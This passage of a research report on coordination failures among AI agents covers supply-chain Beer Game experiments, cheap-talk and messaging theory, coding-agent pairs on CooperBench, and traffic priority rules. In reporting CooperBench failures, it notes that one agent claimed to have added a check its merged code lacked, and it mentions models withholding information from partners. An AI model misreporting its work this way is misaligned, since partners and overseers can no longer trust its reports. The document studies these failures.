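The experiments also included an "orchestrator", a program that sees the whole chain and passes on selected information but places no orders. When it sent every agent that week's customer demand, costs fell by 38% for GPT-4o mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick, 18% for GPT-5 mini and 7% for Qwen. Sharing customer demand also reduced the classical bullwhip effect in the forecasting model of Chen and colleagues. With a spending limit already in place, sharing this information made almost no difference for GPT-5 mini,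 lowering the cost only from $1,608 to $1,596.

More information did not always help. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the stronger models did worse than with current demand alone. Long and colleagues suggest that the extra data distracted them. The volatility analysis may also have misled them, because demand in this game jumps once and then stays constant, but a five-week measure of volatility remains high for several weeks after the jump. An agent that relied on that measure would have kept more stock than it needed.

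Rewording the instructions also had mixed effects. When the researchers replaced the general aim of minimising total costs with the more specific aim of minimising "the weighted average of backlog and holding costs", costs fell by 44% for GPT-4o mini. The paper calls the effect on advanced models negligible, but its appendix shows costs rising by 22% for GPT-5 mini and by 70% for Qwen. A company that adjusted its prompts for one model would need to retest them before switching to another.

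### Training one model for all four stages

Long and colleagues also trained Qwen-3 4B on the game itself, using a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization. All four stages shared one model, and the training repeated these steps:

1. The software plays a group of games with the current model, using randomly generated customer demand.
2. For each order, it adds up the costs from that week to the end of the game. This deals with part of the credit assignment problem, since an order cannot affect costs that came before it.
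3. It compares the result with the same stage's costs from the same week onwards in the other games of the group.
4. It adjusts the model so that orders followed by below-average costs become more likely, and keeps the model from moving too far from its original version.

Suppose the wholesaler's costs from week 6 onwards are $300, $350, $400 and $550 in four games. The average is $400, so the training reinforces the wholesaler's week 6 orders in the first two games and discourages its week 6 order in the fourth.

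After training, the agents again played the standard 25-week game, and each saw only its own stage. The figures for the spending limit are estimated from the reported percentage cuts.

| Qwen-3 4B | Average cost | Highest cost | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Untrained, with a spending limit | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Trained | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

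The spending limit made the agents about as consistent as training did, but training cut costs further. Adding the limit to the trained model brought only small extra gains. The trained agents' average cost was also well below the best student team's $1,583. In the training games, each week's demand varied randomly around a fixed average, so the agents had never practised with the permanent jump from 4 to 8 cases that they faced in the test. Their low cost in the test is therefore encouraging, although it comes from a single demand pattern.

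Training did not help when each stage had a separate model that learned only from its own experience and costs. Extreme orders persisted, and average costs were higher than without training. Long and colleagues conclude that agents trained on local costs fail to coordinate, and in their abstract they attribute the shared model's success to rewards based on the whole system's performance.

Their own description of the experiment contradicts this. They tried four kinds of reward, including the chain's total cost, and found that each agent's own cost from that week onwards worked best. The successful results in the table used that reward. Both the shared model and the separate models therefore learned from each stage's own costs, so a difference in rewards cannot explain why only the shared model succeeded.

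The shared model learned from all four stages at once, while each separate model learned from only a quarter of that experience. When the shared model became steadier, so did every stage. Separate models each have to adapt to three partners that are changing in different ways, which is the moving-target problem that independent learners face. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered most. It suggests that good coordination doesn't require rewarding every agent based on the chain's total cost, at least when one company can train all the agents together.

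### Is this miscoordination?

These failures count as miscoordination only if the agents had the same objective. Long and colleagues say the players shared the goal of minimizing the entire chain's total cost. But the retailer's sample prompt in their appendix contains the instruction to "minimize your total supply chain costs", followed by a list of "the costs you face". This wording could reasonably mean either the retailer's own costs or the whole chain's.

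The ambiguity matters less when customers buy 4 cases every week. Ordering far too much in some games and too little in others doesn't help an agent reduce either its own costs or the chain's, so competing interests probably explain little of the variation in those games.

Miscoordination is harder to separate from individual error. All four stages ran the same model, yet the retailer, whose customers were predictable, ordered much more consistently than the factory. This suggests that the model can handle steady demand and that much of the erratic ordering comes from linking several copies in a chain. But some stage must have introduced the first small variations, and a competent factory can smooth out swings in its customer's orders, as the Suds factory did in Sterman's experiment.

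A substitution test could separate the two. One language model would play the game in a chain with three programs that follow a careful rule for placing orders, and the game would be repeated with the model at each stage.

### Mixing stronger and weaker models

In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) replaced one agent at a time with a stronger language model rather than a fixed rule. They compared two weaker models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, with two that reason at greater length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. Weekly demand was a random number from 0 to 8. They ran 32 games of 20 weeks for each arrangement, with agents seeing either only their own stage or every stage's stock and backlog. The table gives average total costs for teams of four identical agents.

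| All four agents | Own stage only | Stock and backlog shared |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 751 | 585 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 487 | 407 |
| GPT-4.1 | 642 | 586 |
| GPT-5 | 567 | 412 |

Stronger models and shared information both reduced costs, and combining them worked best. But the bullwhip effect appeared in every team. Even the stronger models repeated the mistake that Sterman found in people, giving too little weight to beer on order. A simple program that adjusted its stock target to recent demand showed no significant sign of that mistake or of the bullwhip effect.

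Jiang and colleagues put one stronger agent in a team of weaker agents that didn't share information. When it ran the wholesaler, distributor or factory, that stage's costs fell but the whole chain's total rose. The chain improved modestly only when the stronger agent ran the retailer. This makes sense because the retailer is the only stage that sees real demand, and steadier orders from it help every stage further up the chain.

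The researchers attribute the higher totals partly to self-interest, but they had set up the game so that each agent aimed to minimise its own cost. An upstream agent that saved money at its partners' expense was achieving the goal it had been given. This is closer to conflict than to miscoordination, as this report defines them, so the result does not show that a stronger agent would harm a team with a shared objective.

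The effect of sharing information is uncertain for a similar reason. Jiang and colleagues let the agents see the whole chain but also asked them to make "globally optimal decisions", so the lower costs could come from the information, the new goal, or both. The change of goal might also explain why these results differ from those of Long and colleagues, who found that sharing data on stock and goods in transit helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. Researchers could test this by making each change separately.

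*LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that when only some firms in a chain shared information, the benefits to the whole system could be comparable to those of full sharing. Partial sharing would be much more practical, since firms are often reluctant to show their stock levels to every partner. The study also found that adding a more capable model to a chain of Llama agents could improve stability and overall performance. So a strong agent among weaker ones is not always harmful, and its effect may depend on which models are combined and which stage the strong one runs.

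### The collaboration paradox

*The Collaboration Paradox* (Dhar, 2025) describes a simulation in which cooperation seemed to make a supply chain collapse. A supplier, a manufacturer and a retailer served customers who wanted an average of 10 units a day for 150 days. When each firm followed a fixed order-up-to rule, the chain met only 11 to 12% of customer demand. In the cooperative version, the manufacturer ordered for the whole chain, an arrangement known as vendor-managed inventory. Early forms of this version often met less than 5% of demand.

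The manufacturer ordered enough for everyone but kept all the goods in its own warehouse, which filled up while the retailer ran out. The retailer had stopped placing orders because the manufacturer was now responsible for the retailer's stock, but the manufacturer had no instruction to send anything on.

Dhar first presents this as a product of the agents' interaction rather than a bug, but later attributes it to a flaw in the manufacturer's logic and mentions further errors in how the program counted stock. The final version sent goods to the retailer automatically and met all the demand. Like the fixed rule, it used order-up-to targets, which it took from a short text listing a number for each firm. The fixed rule's poor results are therefore better evidence about its settings than about fixed rules in general.

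The experiment also provides little evidence about how language models behave. Dhar states that ordinary code simulated both the step in which a model would have generated a strategy and the "expert panel" that rated the strategies. The aim was to make the results repeatable. The strategies came from a list written in advance.

The hoarding is still a good example of miscoordination, because each firm was waiting for the other to act. The manufacturer's policy of waiting for orders would presumably have worked with a retailer that placed them, and the retailer's policy of waiting for deliveries did work once the manufacturer sent them. A company could make the same mistake with language-model agents if it told one to take over a task without checking who would do the rest.

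### From simulation to real supply chains

None of these studies includes results from a company that lets language models place its orders. Long and colleagues write that autonomous supply chains have arrived "at least in the lab", and advise companies to begin with small trials under strict limits or with a simulation of their own supply chain. The Beer Game has one product and one supplier per stage, but a real company may have thousands of products, suppliers that fail without warning and customers who go elsewhere when a delivery is late.

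Dhar suggests running agents in "shadow mode", where they receive real data and recommend orders while human planners make the decisions. This would be a safe way to find agents that misread their instructions or recommend absurd quantities, but it could easily miss the agent bullwhip. The recommendations would not change anyone's stock, so a small difference in one week's order could not grow into a larger one the next week.

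## Does letting agents communicate solve the problem?

One message could end the standoff in the narrow street. If car 1 sends "you go first" and car 2 receives it, car 2 drives on while car 1 waits, which is the best possible result. Neither car has to guess what the other will do, because the message provides evidence that the cars couldn't get by reasoning about each other.

### Announcing a plan

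In *Cheap Talk* (1996), the economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin examine when a receiver should believe such a message. Cheap talk is communication that binds nobody and doesn't itself change anyone's payoff. An announced plan is self-committing if the sender would want to carry it out once the receiver believed it, and self-signalling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it only when it is true. In Aumann's Stag Hunt, "I will hunt stag" is self-committing but not self-signalling, because a hunter who means to hunt hare also gains if his partner goes after the stag.

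When both cars share one payoff, car 2 has good reason to believe car 1's message "you go first." If car 2 believes it and goes, car 1 does best by waiting. If car 1 meant to go, the message would cause a crash, so car 1 would have no reason to send it. Hammond and colleagues rely on this advantage when they predict that miscoordination will decline as AI systems get better at communicating.

The argument assumes that one car speaks and the other listens. Two identical cars may both send "you go first" at the same moment and remain deadlocked. But conflicting messages do no damage, so the cars can try again. Suppose each car tosses a coin to choose between "I'll go" and "you go". Half the time, one sends "I'll go" and the other sends "you go", so they agree. The probability that they agree within ten rounds is 99.9%, which takes at most a second if each round lasts a tenth of a second. Without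 messages, the best shared policy for a single decision was worth only 1/12 of a successful crossing.

Both cars must also understand the words the same way. Farrell and Rabin point out that cheap talk always allows a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores every message, so the sender has no reason to choose one over another. A common language makes this unlikely between language models, but it doesn't remove every ambiguity. The two copies of grok-3 both wrote in English but gave maze positions in opposite orders.

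### Messages that may get lost

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses analysed unreliable messages in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), using a puzzle called the coordinated attack. Two generals are camped on opposite hills with the enemy between them. They win if both attack at dawn, but a general who attacks alone loses his army. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture, and neither will attack unless they have arranged it by message.

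General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn". If the messenger gets through, B knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows, so B can't be sure that A will attack. B sends a confirmation. If it arrives, A knows that B knows, but B doesn't know whether it arrived. Each confirmation adds one more level of knowledge, but common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so no finite number of confirmations can create it.

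A cleverer exchange of messages can't solve the problem either:

1. Suppose a procedure guarantees that neither general ever attacks alone, and sometimes leads both to attack.
2. Among all the cases in which both attack, take one with the fewest delivered messages. At least one message must have arrived, because without any the generals stay put.
3. Whoever sent the last delivered message received nothing afterwards, so he can't tell whether it arrived. He attacks either way.
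4. If the enemy had captured that messenger, the sender would still have attacked, and the guarantee would have required the other general to attack too.
5. That would be a joint attack with one fewer delivered message, which contradicts step 2.

The proof shows that the generals can't guarantee success, but they can still succeed almost every time. Suppose A attacks at dawn whatever happens and sends five messengers, each with an independent 10% chance of capture. B then fails to hear of the plan once in 100,000 attempts, on average. Computer networks similarly resend data until the remaining risk of failure is acceptable.

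In *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), the economist Ariel Rubinstein described a case in which even a tiny risk of losing a message seems to ruin coordination. Two players each choose whether to stay or switch. Staying is normally right, but in a rare emergency both get 10 if both switch. A player who switches alone loses 20, while the other gets nothing. Only player 1 sees the emergency. Her computer then sends a message to player 2's computer, and the two computers automatically confirm every message they receive, including confirmations, until one is lost. The payoffs here are illustrative, as is the assumption that 10% of messages are lost.

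If player 2 receives nothing, he assumes that conditions are normal and stays. Now suppose there is an emergency and player 1 gets no confirmation. Either her message was lost (a 10% chance) or it arrived and the confirmation was lost (9%). The first is slightly more likely, at about 53%, and in that case player 2 stays. Even if he would switch in the other case, her expected payoff from switching is only 0.474 × 10 - 0.526 × 20 ≈ -5.8, so she stays. A player 2 who has received one message but no reply faces the same odds, so he stays too. The same reasoning applies after any number of confirmations. Two perfectly rational players would stay even after 17 messages, although both know about the emergency. Rubinstein found it hard to imagine real people doing so.

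This result matters less for agents that share an objective, because it depends on the lone switcher bearing the whole loss. Suppose instead that both lose 20 whenever only one switches, and that player 2 switches if he receives any message. When player 1 gets no confirmation, switching is still worth -5.8, but staying is now worth -9.5, because player 2 will switch alone if her message did arrive. She should therefore switch in every emergency. They then average 0.9 × 10 - 0.1 × 20 = 7 in emergencies, and neither can improve on this by changing only its own policy. Sending the first message three times raises the average to 9.97. Never switching is also still an equilibrium, so the designer has to give both agents the better policy.

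### Messages between cars

Cars can often coordinate so that a lost message causes only a delay. Suppose the rule on a narrow hill is that the downhill car goes first, but this time it would be quicker to let the uphill car through. If only the uphill car departs from the rule, both cars go and may crash, but if only the downhill car does, both wait. The downhill car should therefore depart from the rule first, by sending "you go" and waiting, and the uphill car should move only if the message arrives. The coordinated-attack proof doesn't rule this out, because it concerns a problem in which either general is defeated if he attacks alone, so neither can safely act first.

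Delayed messages matter as well as lost ones. *Multi-Agent Coordination in Autonomous Vehicle Routing* (Saifullah and Palmer, 2025) reports that an existing message standard has cars broadcast their position, speed and heading ten times a second, and that one of the radio systems used for it delivers messages within tens of milliseconds. At 50 km/h, a car moves about 1.4 metres between broadcasts. If each broadcast had an independent 10% chance of being lost, five in a row would be lost once in 100,000 times. In practice, a building or lorry that blocks one message will probably block the next few too, so a car still needs to be able to stop safely when it receives no messages.

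Halpern and Moses showed that uncertain delivery times also prevent common knowledge, even if every message arrives, because the sender can't tell exactly when. Accurate clocks solve the timing problem. If both cars know that no message takes longer than 100 milliseconds, one car can send "the new order applies from 12:00:01" at 12:00:00, and the plan will be common knowledge by the time it takes effect. But this requires guaranteed delivery, which radio can't provide.

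### Coding agents with a chat channel

Messages between programs in a data centre almost never get lost, so experiments there can test what communication achieves when messages arrive reliably. *CooperBench*, by Khatua and colleagues, has 652 tasks built from 12 open-source software libraries. Each task gives two agents a different feature to add, and each agent sees only its own feature's description and works on its own copy of the code. An agent can write to its partner at any time, and the partner sees the message at its next step. Software then merges their changes and tests both features.

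The researchers made sure that the features were compatible by writing code that combined them. But in 77% of tasks, the solutions they wrote for the separate features conflicted, so agents that ignored each other were likely to clash.

The chat channel made no statistically significant difference to the pairs' low success rate, although the agents spent as much as 20% of their steps using it. They probably still had enough steps left for coding, since the researchers saw no improvement when they raised the limit of 100 actions.

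Messages did reduce merge conflicts, in which both agents change the same part of the code in different ways. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of pairs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn, compared with 51.5% of other pairs. Agents that plan early may differ in other ways, but the pattern held in seven of the eight groups of tasks sorted by difficulty. Successful pairs also mentioned specific files and line numbers more often.

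The agents' changes could merge without conflicts and still not work together. In one failure, the agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use.

These agents did not have exactly the same objective, since each was trying to get its own feature into the merged code. But competing interests seem unlikely to explain much of the failure, because an unresolvable merge conflict made both agents fail and neither gained anything by breaking the other's feature.

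### Why the messages failed

Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed pairs and assigned each failure a cause.

| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectation | 42% | One agent announced what it would add to a file, and the other wrote its own code as if the addition would not be there |
| Broken commitment | 32% | An agent promised to add a check and later reported that it had, but the merged code didn't contain it |
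| Missing information | 26% | One agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no answer |

With only 50 cases, the order of the causes is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals are about 29 to 56% for wrong expectations and 16 to 40% for missing information. *AECP* (2026), a paper that proposes a stricter way for coding agents to exchange information, points out that in cases of wrong expectations and broken commitments, the agents did communicate, but their later actions didn't match what they had said. Together these two causes account for 74% of the failures (with an interval of about 60 to 84%), and a better channel would not have helped in those cases.

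Khatua and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training may be partly responsible for the wrong expectations. Developers train models to be wary of claims they can't verify, because users may try to mislead them. An agent that is told "I added the handler at line 50" can't check this, because its partner is working in a separate copy of the code, so it may carry on as if the handler did not exist.

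### Has the gap narrowed?

Later results with GPT-5.5 suggest that the answer depends on what the agents can share. CooperBench (2026) reports on its project website a test on the full set of tasks in which agents could fetch each other's code through git, a standard tool for combining programmers' work. ProKil (2026) reports a smaller test in *docs*, a note in the benchmark's code repository, that also included pairs that could only exchange messages.

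| Model and tasks | What the pair could share | One agent | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, full set | Messages | about 50% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5, 50 tasks | Messages | 48% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5, 50 tasks | Messages and code | 48% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5, full set | Messages and code | 56% | 51% |

With messages alone, the newer model's success rate still fell by about half when it worked in pairs. Access to the partner's code removed most of the gap. The results on the 50-task subset don't settle whether pairs with shared code can do better than one agent, because each figure comes from a single run. The pair was ahead in the first run, but when the project repeated the comparison on the same subset, one agent solved 27 tasks and the pair solved 25. The full set is better evidence, and there the pair was slightly behind.

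The project also tested a more organised team, in which one agent led and combined the work. The two agents' shared folder helped far more than their special format for requests and replies. Removing the folder cut successes from 31 of 50 to 15. Removing the format instead raised them to 35, but made almost no difference on the full set.

Agents can communicate well and still skip an essential step. According to ProKil, two GPT-5.5 agents in a trial run divided a job evenly, claimed their first task within 27 seconds and marked all five tasks as done. Both had downloaded the other's code, but neither had merged it into its own, so both features failed. The developers then rewrote the instructions to require merging. In the next run, both agents merged, and the code passed 33 of 34 tests. This is only one task, but it suggests that clearer instructions are enough to fix some failures. Khatua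 and colleagues, however, had found that better prompts brought only marginal gains.

CooperBench's website reports that in 72% of failures with shared code, the tests couldn't run, usually because the combined code was broken. Many of the 32% of pairs that submitted identical code probably coordinated successfully and included both features, although the website treats them all as failures in which one feature had disappeared. They can't all have failed, because the website also says a merge conflict, which affected 56% of pairs, leaves only one agent's feature in place. If all the conflicting and identical pairs had failed, no more than 13% could have passed, but 51% did.

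Results for another 2026 model are closer to those from January. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 tasks. One agent solved 26, two agents that split the features solved 13, and two agents whose software enforced rules such as reviewing each other's changes solved 28. The two-task lead over the single agent is too small to mean much, but the difference between 13 and 28 is substantial.

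Du and colleagues also found faults in the benchmark. In one task, a setting is called "compress" in the instructions but "compression" in the tests, so an agent that follows the instructions fails. They excluded 183 of the 652 task pairs for such reasons. They were also testing their own system, and the exclusions improved its position against its closest rival. For GPT-5.5, however, the exclusions widened the gap between one agent and a pair with shared code from 5 percentage points to about 7, so faulty tasks do not explain the gap.

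### Earlier work on vehicles and supply chains

Extra information can also do harm if agents act on it badly. Saifullah and Palmer simulated 15 to 55 vehicles on a network of 86 intersections, with 6 or 20 obstacles that each held up a vehicle for 10 seconds. In most versions of the simulation, vehicles shared information about the obstacles they met.

| What the vehicles did | Average journey |
|---|---|
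| Met no obstacles | 19 seconds |
| Waited at each obstacle, without messages | 36 seconds |
| Exchanged messages but still waited | 37 seconds |
| Exchanged messages and rerouted, without memory | 105 seconds |
| Exchanged messages and remembered obstacles | 32 seconds |
| Exchanged messages, remembered obstacles and rerouted | 33 seconds |

Messages alone did not help, because the vehicles had no way to use them. Rerouting without memory nearly tripled journey times, because a vehicle that had waited 8 seconds at one obstacle turned back, met a second one, and then often chose a route past the first again. Once vehicles remembered where the obstacles were, they stopped looping between them.

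The settings exaggerate the effect. Vehicles stopped waiting after 8 seconds, although they could have got through after another 2, and had to start waiting again at the next obstacle. The paper's introduction gives the increase in journey time as 542%, but its table of results gives 190%. A forgetful vehicle could drive in circles even on an empty road, so by the substitution test this is mainly an individual error. Messages may have made it worse, because rerouting became more frequent as the number of vehicles grew. The experiment did not test rerouting without messages, so it can't separate the effect of messages from the effect of rerouting.

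Researchers hoped that language models would make it much cheaper for firms in a supply chain to reach agreement. In *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain*, Jannelli, Schöpf and colleagues (2024) explain that earlier software agents needed fixed message formats and a lot of expert work, which small firms couldn't afford. Their language-model agents could instead discuss orders with neighbouring firms in ordinary language and use other software for calculations. In a simulated supply chain, they found that better communication mattered more in some situations and calculation tools in others. They also warned managers about the agents' limitations.

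The firms' interests only partly align in such negotiations. Jannelli and colleagues assume that each firm has its own goals, although all want to reach some agreement. A factory that promises to deliver 100 cases may have reasons to break its promise that it wouldn't have if it shared the retailer's objective. Even when agents share an objective, the value of an agreement on quantities depends on the orders they then place. Agents in the 2026 Beer Game experiments often misjudged their own orders, although sharing information about customer demand helped.

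### Will more capable agents solve it?

*CoCoBench* (2026), a test of planning for teams of robots or similar agents, provides some evidence for the prediction by Hammond and colleagues, as does the falling collaboration tax in Sun and colleagues' puzzles. Average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly stable as teams grew, while InternVL3.5-8B, a small model, fell from 16.9% to 7.7%. Messages generally helped agents that planned separately, but these agents still did worse than when planning was done with a view of the whole situation.

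The coding results are harder to reconcile with the prediction. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are better programmers than the models in the original study, yet pairs of them could still succeed only about half as often as a single agent. But the prediction is about communication and reasoning about others, which may improve more slowly than programming. Ability did not predict success in the experiment by Yadav and colleagues either. There, models that had been withholding information cooperated when they received a small bonus for sending it, and models that had struggled with the task improved when given explicit steps. More capable models might still have needed the bonus or the steps.

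Progress on a fixed set of tasks can also be misleading. Khatua and colleagues found that the gap between one agent and two was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. As models improve, those tasks become easy, and the gap should shrink even if the models coordinate no better. It could then reappear on harder tasks that a single agent previously couldn't do. Coordination problems may also show up in larger teams. In a small test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline would be inevitable if each agent added a feature and every feature had to work. But if features failed independently at the two-agent rate, success would have fallen only to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four.

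### Choosing a plan and carrying it out

Messages work best when agents have several good plans and only need to agree on one. Two robots at identical charging points, or two cars at a gap, can do so quickly if they understand each other and can break a tie. Messages can also prevent failures like the one in Dhar's simulation, where the retailer expected deliveries and the manufacturer expected orders. One question would have revealed that neither company was responsible for sending the goods.

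Agents that agree on a plan may still fail to do what they promised, or fail to take their partner's promises into account. To avoid this, they have to remember the plan throughout the work and notice when the work departs from it. Shared code helps because an agent can check what its partner has done instead of relying on a description. Similarly, a car can see whether another car has actually stopped.

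Some announcements can make the problem worse. If 100 robotaxis all hear that a side street is clear, they all have the same reason to go there, even though it has room for only 60. Sending each car's plan to every other car would take 9,900 individual messages, and the cars could change their plans as soon as the messages arrived.

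## Which design rules make coordination reliable?

If robotaxis can't settle which of them should take the side street by exchanging messages, designers need another way to give them different roles. Designers can use random choice, a difference between the cars, a published rule or a central planner.

### Random timing

In the narrow street, the best random policy for a single decision was for each car to go with a probability of 1/12, which still led to a crash in about 1 standoff in 23. No company could accept that crash rate, so random timing is usable only if a car that has started can notice the other one and stop.

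The ability to abort also changes the best probability of starting. If both cars starting is no worse than both waiting, each car should start half the time, like the two speakers whose telephone call cut out. The standoff then ends after two rounds on average instead of about six.

Brakes and sensors sometimes fail, though. Suppose one double start in 1,000 still ends in a crash. When each car goes half the time, there is one double start for every two successful crossings, so about one standoff in 2,000 ends in a crash. When *p* is 1/12, about one standoff in 22,000 does.

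Real cars don't move in rounds, but each can wait for a random time before it starts. If the wait is equally likely to be any length up to 3 seconds, and a car needs half a second to notice that the other has moved, both start in about 31% of standoffs. With waits of up to 10 seconds, that falls to about 10%, but the first car starts after 3.3 seconds on average instead of 1 second.

In larger groups, each agent should wait more often before acting. If six cars reach a junction and each goes at random half the time, exactly one moves in only 9% of rounds, compared with 40% if each goes one time in six. Every car therefore needs a rough count of the others.

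### Fixed priority

A fixed priority avoids these delays if both cars can detect the same difference between them. For example, each car could have a unique number, and the car with the lower number would go first. No two cars would share a number, so the order would never be ambiguous. But a car would need a message or a readable plate to learn another car's number, companies would have to share one numbering system, and the lower-numbered car would always go first.

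Position is easier to observe. In one test by Qi and colleagues, two simulated cars met at a narrow passage, and the car closer to it was supposed to go first. They succeeded in 76 of 100 encounters. The failures came when the cars were about equally close, because noise and delay made them judge differently which was closer.

A backup rule for close calls can still fail. If the rule is "when the distances differ by less than 2 metres, the uphill car goes first", one car might measure a difference of 1.9 metres and the other 2.1. The first would then apply the backup rule and the second the main rule, and they would clash whenever the two rules favour different cars. It is safer to rely on a distinction that has no close calls, such as uphill versus downhill, although a flat street doesn't have one.

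Any fixed priority rule can also cause a stall if the agent with priority can't move. Qi and colleagues simulated two robot arms that had to carry cubes across the same table. When one arm always had priority, the arms finished the task in only 11 of 20 trials, partly because the second arm kept waiting while the first was stuck. Limiting the wait would help, but the first arm might recover just as the second starts to move.

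### Letting the roles emerge

Qi and colleagues' opinion-guided method, published in August 2026, uses five steps to turn each car's opinion into a role, without fixing which car has priority. The opinion is a number that shows which plan the car leans towards.

1. The designers list the joint actions that count as success. For the narrow street, these are "car 1 goes and car 2 waits" and the reverse.
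2. They divide each car's possible actions into two groups, one for each role.
3. On the road, each car estimates the other's opinion by comparing its movement with what each role would look like.
4. Each car adjusts its own opinion for a short, fixed time.
5. When the time is up, a positive opinion selects one role and a negative opinion the other. The car picks an action that works with anything the other might do in the opposite role, and the process repeats.

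In the simplest version of step 4, car 1's opinion *z*₁ follows the equation

rate of change of *z*₁ = -*az*₁ + ρ tanh(κ(*z*₁ - *z*₂))

and car 2 uses the same equation with the numbers swapped. The first term pulls the opinion back to zero. The second pushes it away from the other car's opinion, and the function tanh keeps that push between -ρ and ρ. If the two opinions are small and opposite, *z* and -*z*, the equation is approximately

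rate of change of *z* = (2κρ - *a*)*z*

so a slight lean grows whenever ρ is above *a*/(2κ). With *a* and κ at 1 and ρ at 2, a lean of 0.01 reaches about 0.2 after one unit of time, and the opinions settle near 2 and -2. One car goes and the other waits.

If the two opinions are exactly equal, the second term is zero and both opinions shrink to zero. Two copies that start in the same state and receive the same inputs therefore stay undecided. The proof covers "almost every" starting point, and on a real street, small differences in sensor readings should be enough to make the cars' opinions differ.

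The researchers prove that the cars will reach one of the acceptable plans if each role includes a response that works against the opposite role, ρ is above the threshold, the opinions settle before each decision, and each car reads the other's lean accurately enough. This holds for any willing partner, whether it is adaptable, already committed to one plan, or a copy.

In simulated motorway merging, the method merged safely in all 100 trials against fixed-speed cars and all 100 against copies with random preferences. The robot arms succeeded in all 20 trials, compared with three when the researchers removed the link between the arms' opinions. Twenty trials is a small sample, since a method that failed one time in ten would still succeed in all 20 about 12% of the time.

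The assumptions are a bigger limitation. Both cars need the same list of acceptable plans, which the researchers compare to the traffic conventions that drivers learn from experience. In the narrow-passage test, each car also knew where the other was going, but cars from different companies would normally have to guess. The limit to two agents and two options is also hard to remove. With three or more agents, the opinions may not settle into compatible roles. Qi and colleagues simulated ten cars on one map, but assumed that no car met more than one other at a time.

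*Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard, 2026) uses similar equations for groups of any size. Each robot calculates when it and a neighbour would each occupy the area where their paths cross. If the times overlap, the robot due to arrive first tends to speed up and the other to slow down. A robot with several conflicts gives most weight to the most urgent one. The researchers derive conditions that rule out collisions, deadlock and livelock, in which agents keep adjusting but make no progress.

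That method doesn't solve the narrow-street problem, because it changes only a robot's speed. The contested stretch of each path extends *d*/sin(α) either side of the crossing point, where *d* is the safe distance and α is the angle between the paths. If *d* is 2 metres, this distance is 2 metres at a right angle, 11.5 metres at 10 degrees, and unlimited when two cars meet head-on. Sinhmar and colleagues leave such encounters to software that plans a new path. In *Symmetry-Breaking in Multi-Agent Navigation* (2025), Nakao, Kasaura and Kozuno trained a planner to decide how robots should pass one another. Their robots see each other's positions and speeds but not each other's goals, which is a more realistic assumption for strangers.

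### Laws for machines

A designer can also settle roles before any agents meet. In *On Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1995), the computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied social laws, which forbid certain actions in certain situations. A social law is useful if every agent that obeys it can still reach its goals, provided that the others obey it too. The rule "downhill cars wait" is useful because it prevents crashes on the narrow street and still lets every car through, whereas a law that banned all cars from the street would prevent crashes but let no one through.

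Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. This is a limited obstacle because designers need to find the law only once, and most roads already have workable ones.

A rule that decides which of any two cars goes first can still fail for a larger group. In many countries, drivers must give way to traffic from the right. If two cars arrive on neighbouring roads, one of them always has priority. But if cars arrive at a crossroads from all four sides, each has another on its right, so all four wait. Cheng and colleagues searched for this kind of closed loop of waiting cars in simulations. To avoid it, the rule has to put all the cars in a single order, such as north, east, south and west.

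Social laws also depend on everyone following the same one. In the driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues, each car had learned a reasonable law for letting an ambulance through, but the laws came from different countries.

### What vehicles can tell one another

Standards bodies have mainly agreed on names for the kinds of cooperation between vehicles. FAME's *CDA cooperation classes* (2024), a glossary entry from an EU-funded project, lists the four classes in J3216, a document from the engineering body SAE. The examples in the table are illustrative.

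| Class | What it involves | Example in the narrow street |
|---|---|---|
| A: status sharing | Current position and speed | "I am 40 metres from the gap" |
| B: intent sharing | Planned movements | "I plan to wait" |
| C: agreement seeking | Proposals and replies | "May I go first?" |
| D: prescriptive | Instructions that the vehicle follows | A roadside unit tells car 1 to go |

A higher class of cooperation doesn't automatically prevent a standoff. Status sharing could make the "closer car goes first" rule more reliable because both cars could use the same measurements. Intent sharing doesn't help if both cars announce that they plan to wait. Agreement seeking works once the cars have a way to choose between conflicting proposals.

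SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), the current edition of J3216, requires no particular message format. It also states that it should not be taken to suggest that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe. SAE has described some uses in more detail. For example, its *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) sets out a merge in which roadside equipment directs the cars, along with a test procedure for simulators and test tracks.

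The radio systems for vehicle messages are still changing. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reserved 75 megahertz of radio spectrum for these messages, but according to its *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024), the planned services had not materialised after 20 years. The FCC therefore kept only 30 megahertz for vehicles and chose a newer system, C-V2X, which is based on mobile-phone technology. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that users of the older system must convert or stop within two years, and that the older system's licences can't run past 14 December 2026.

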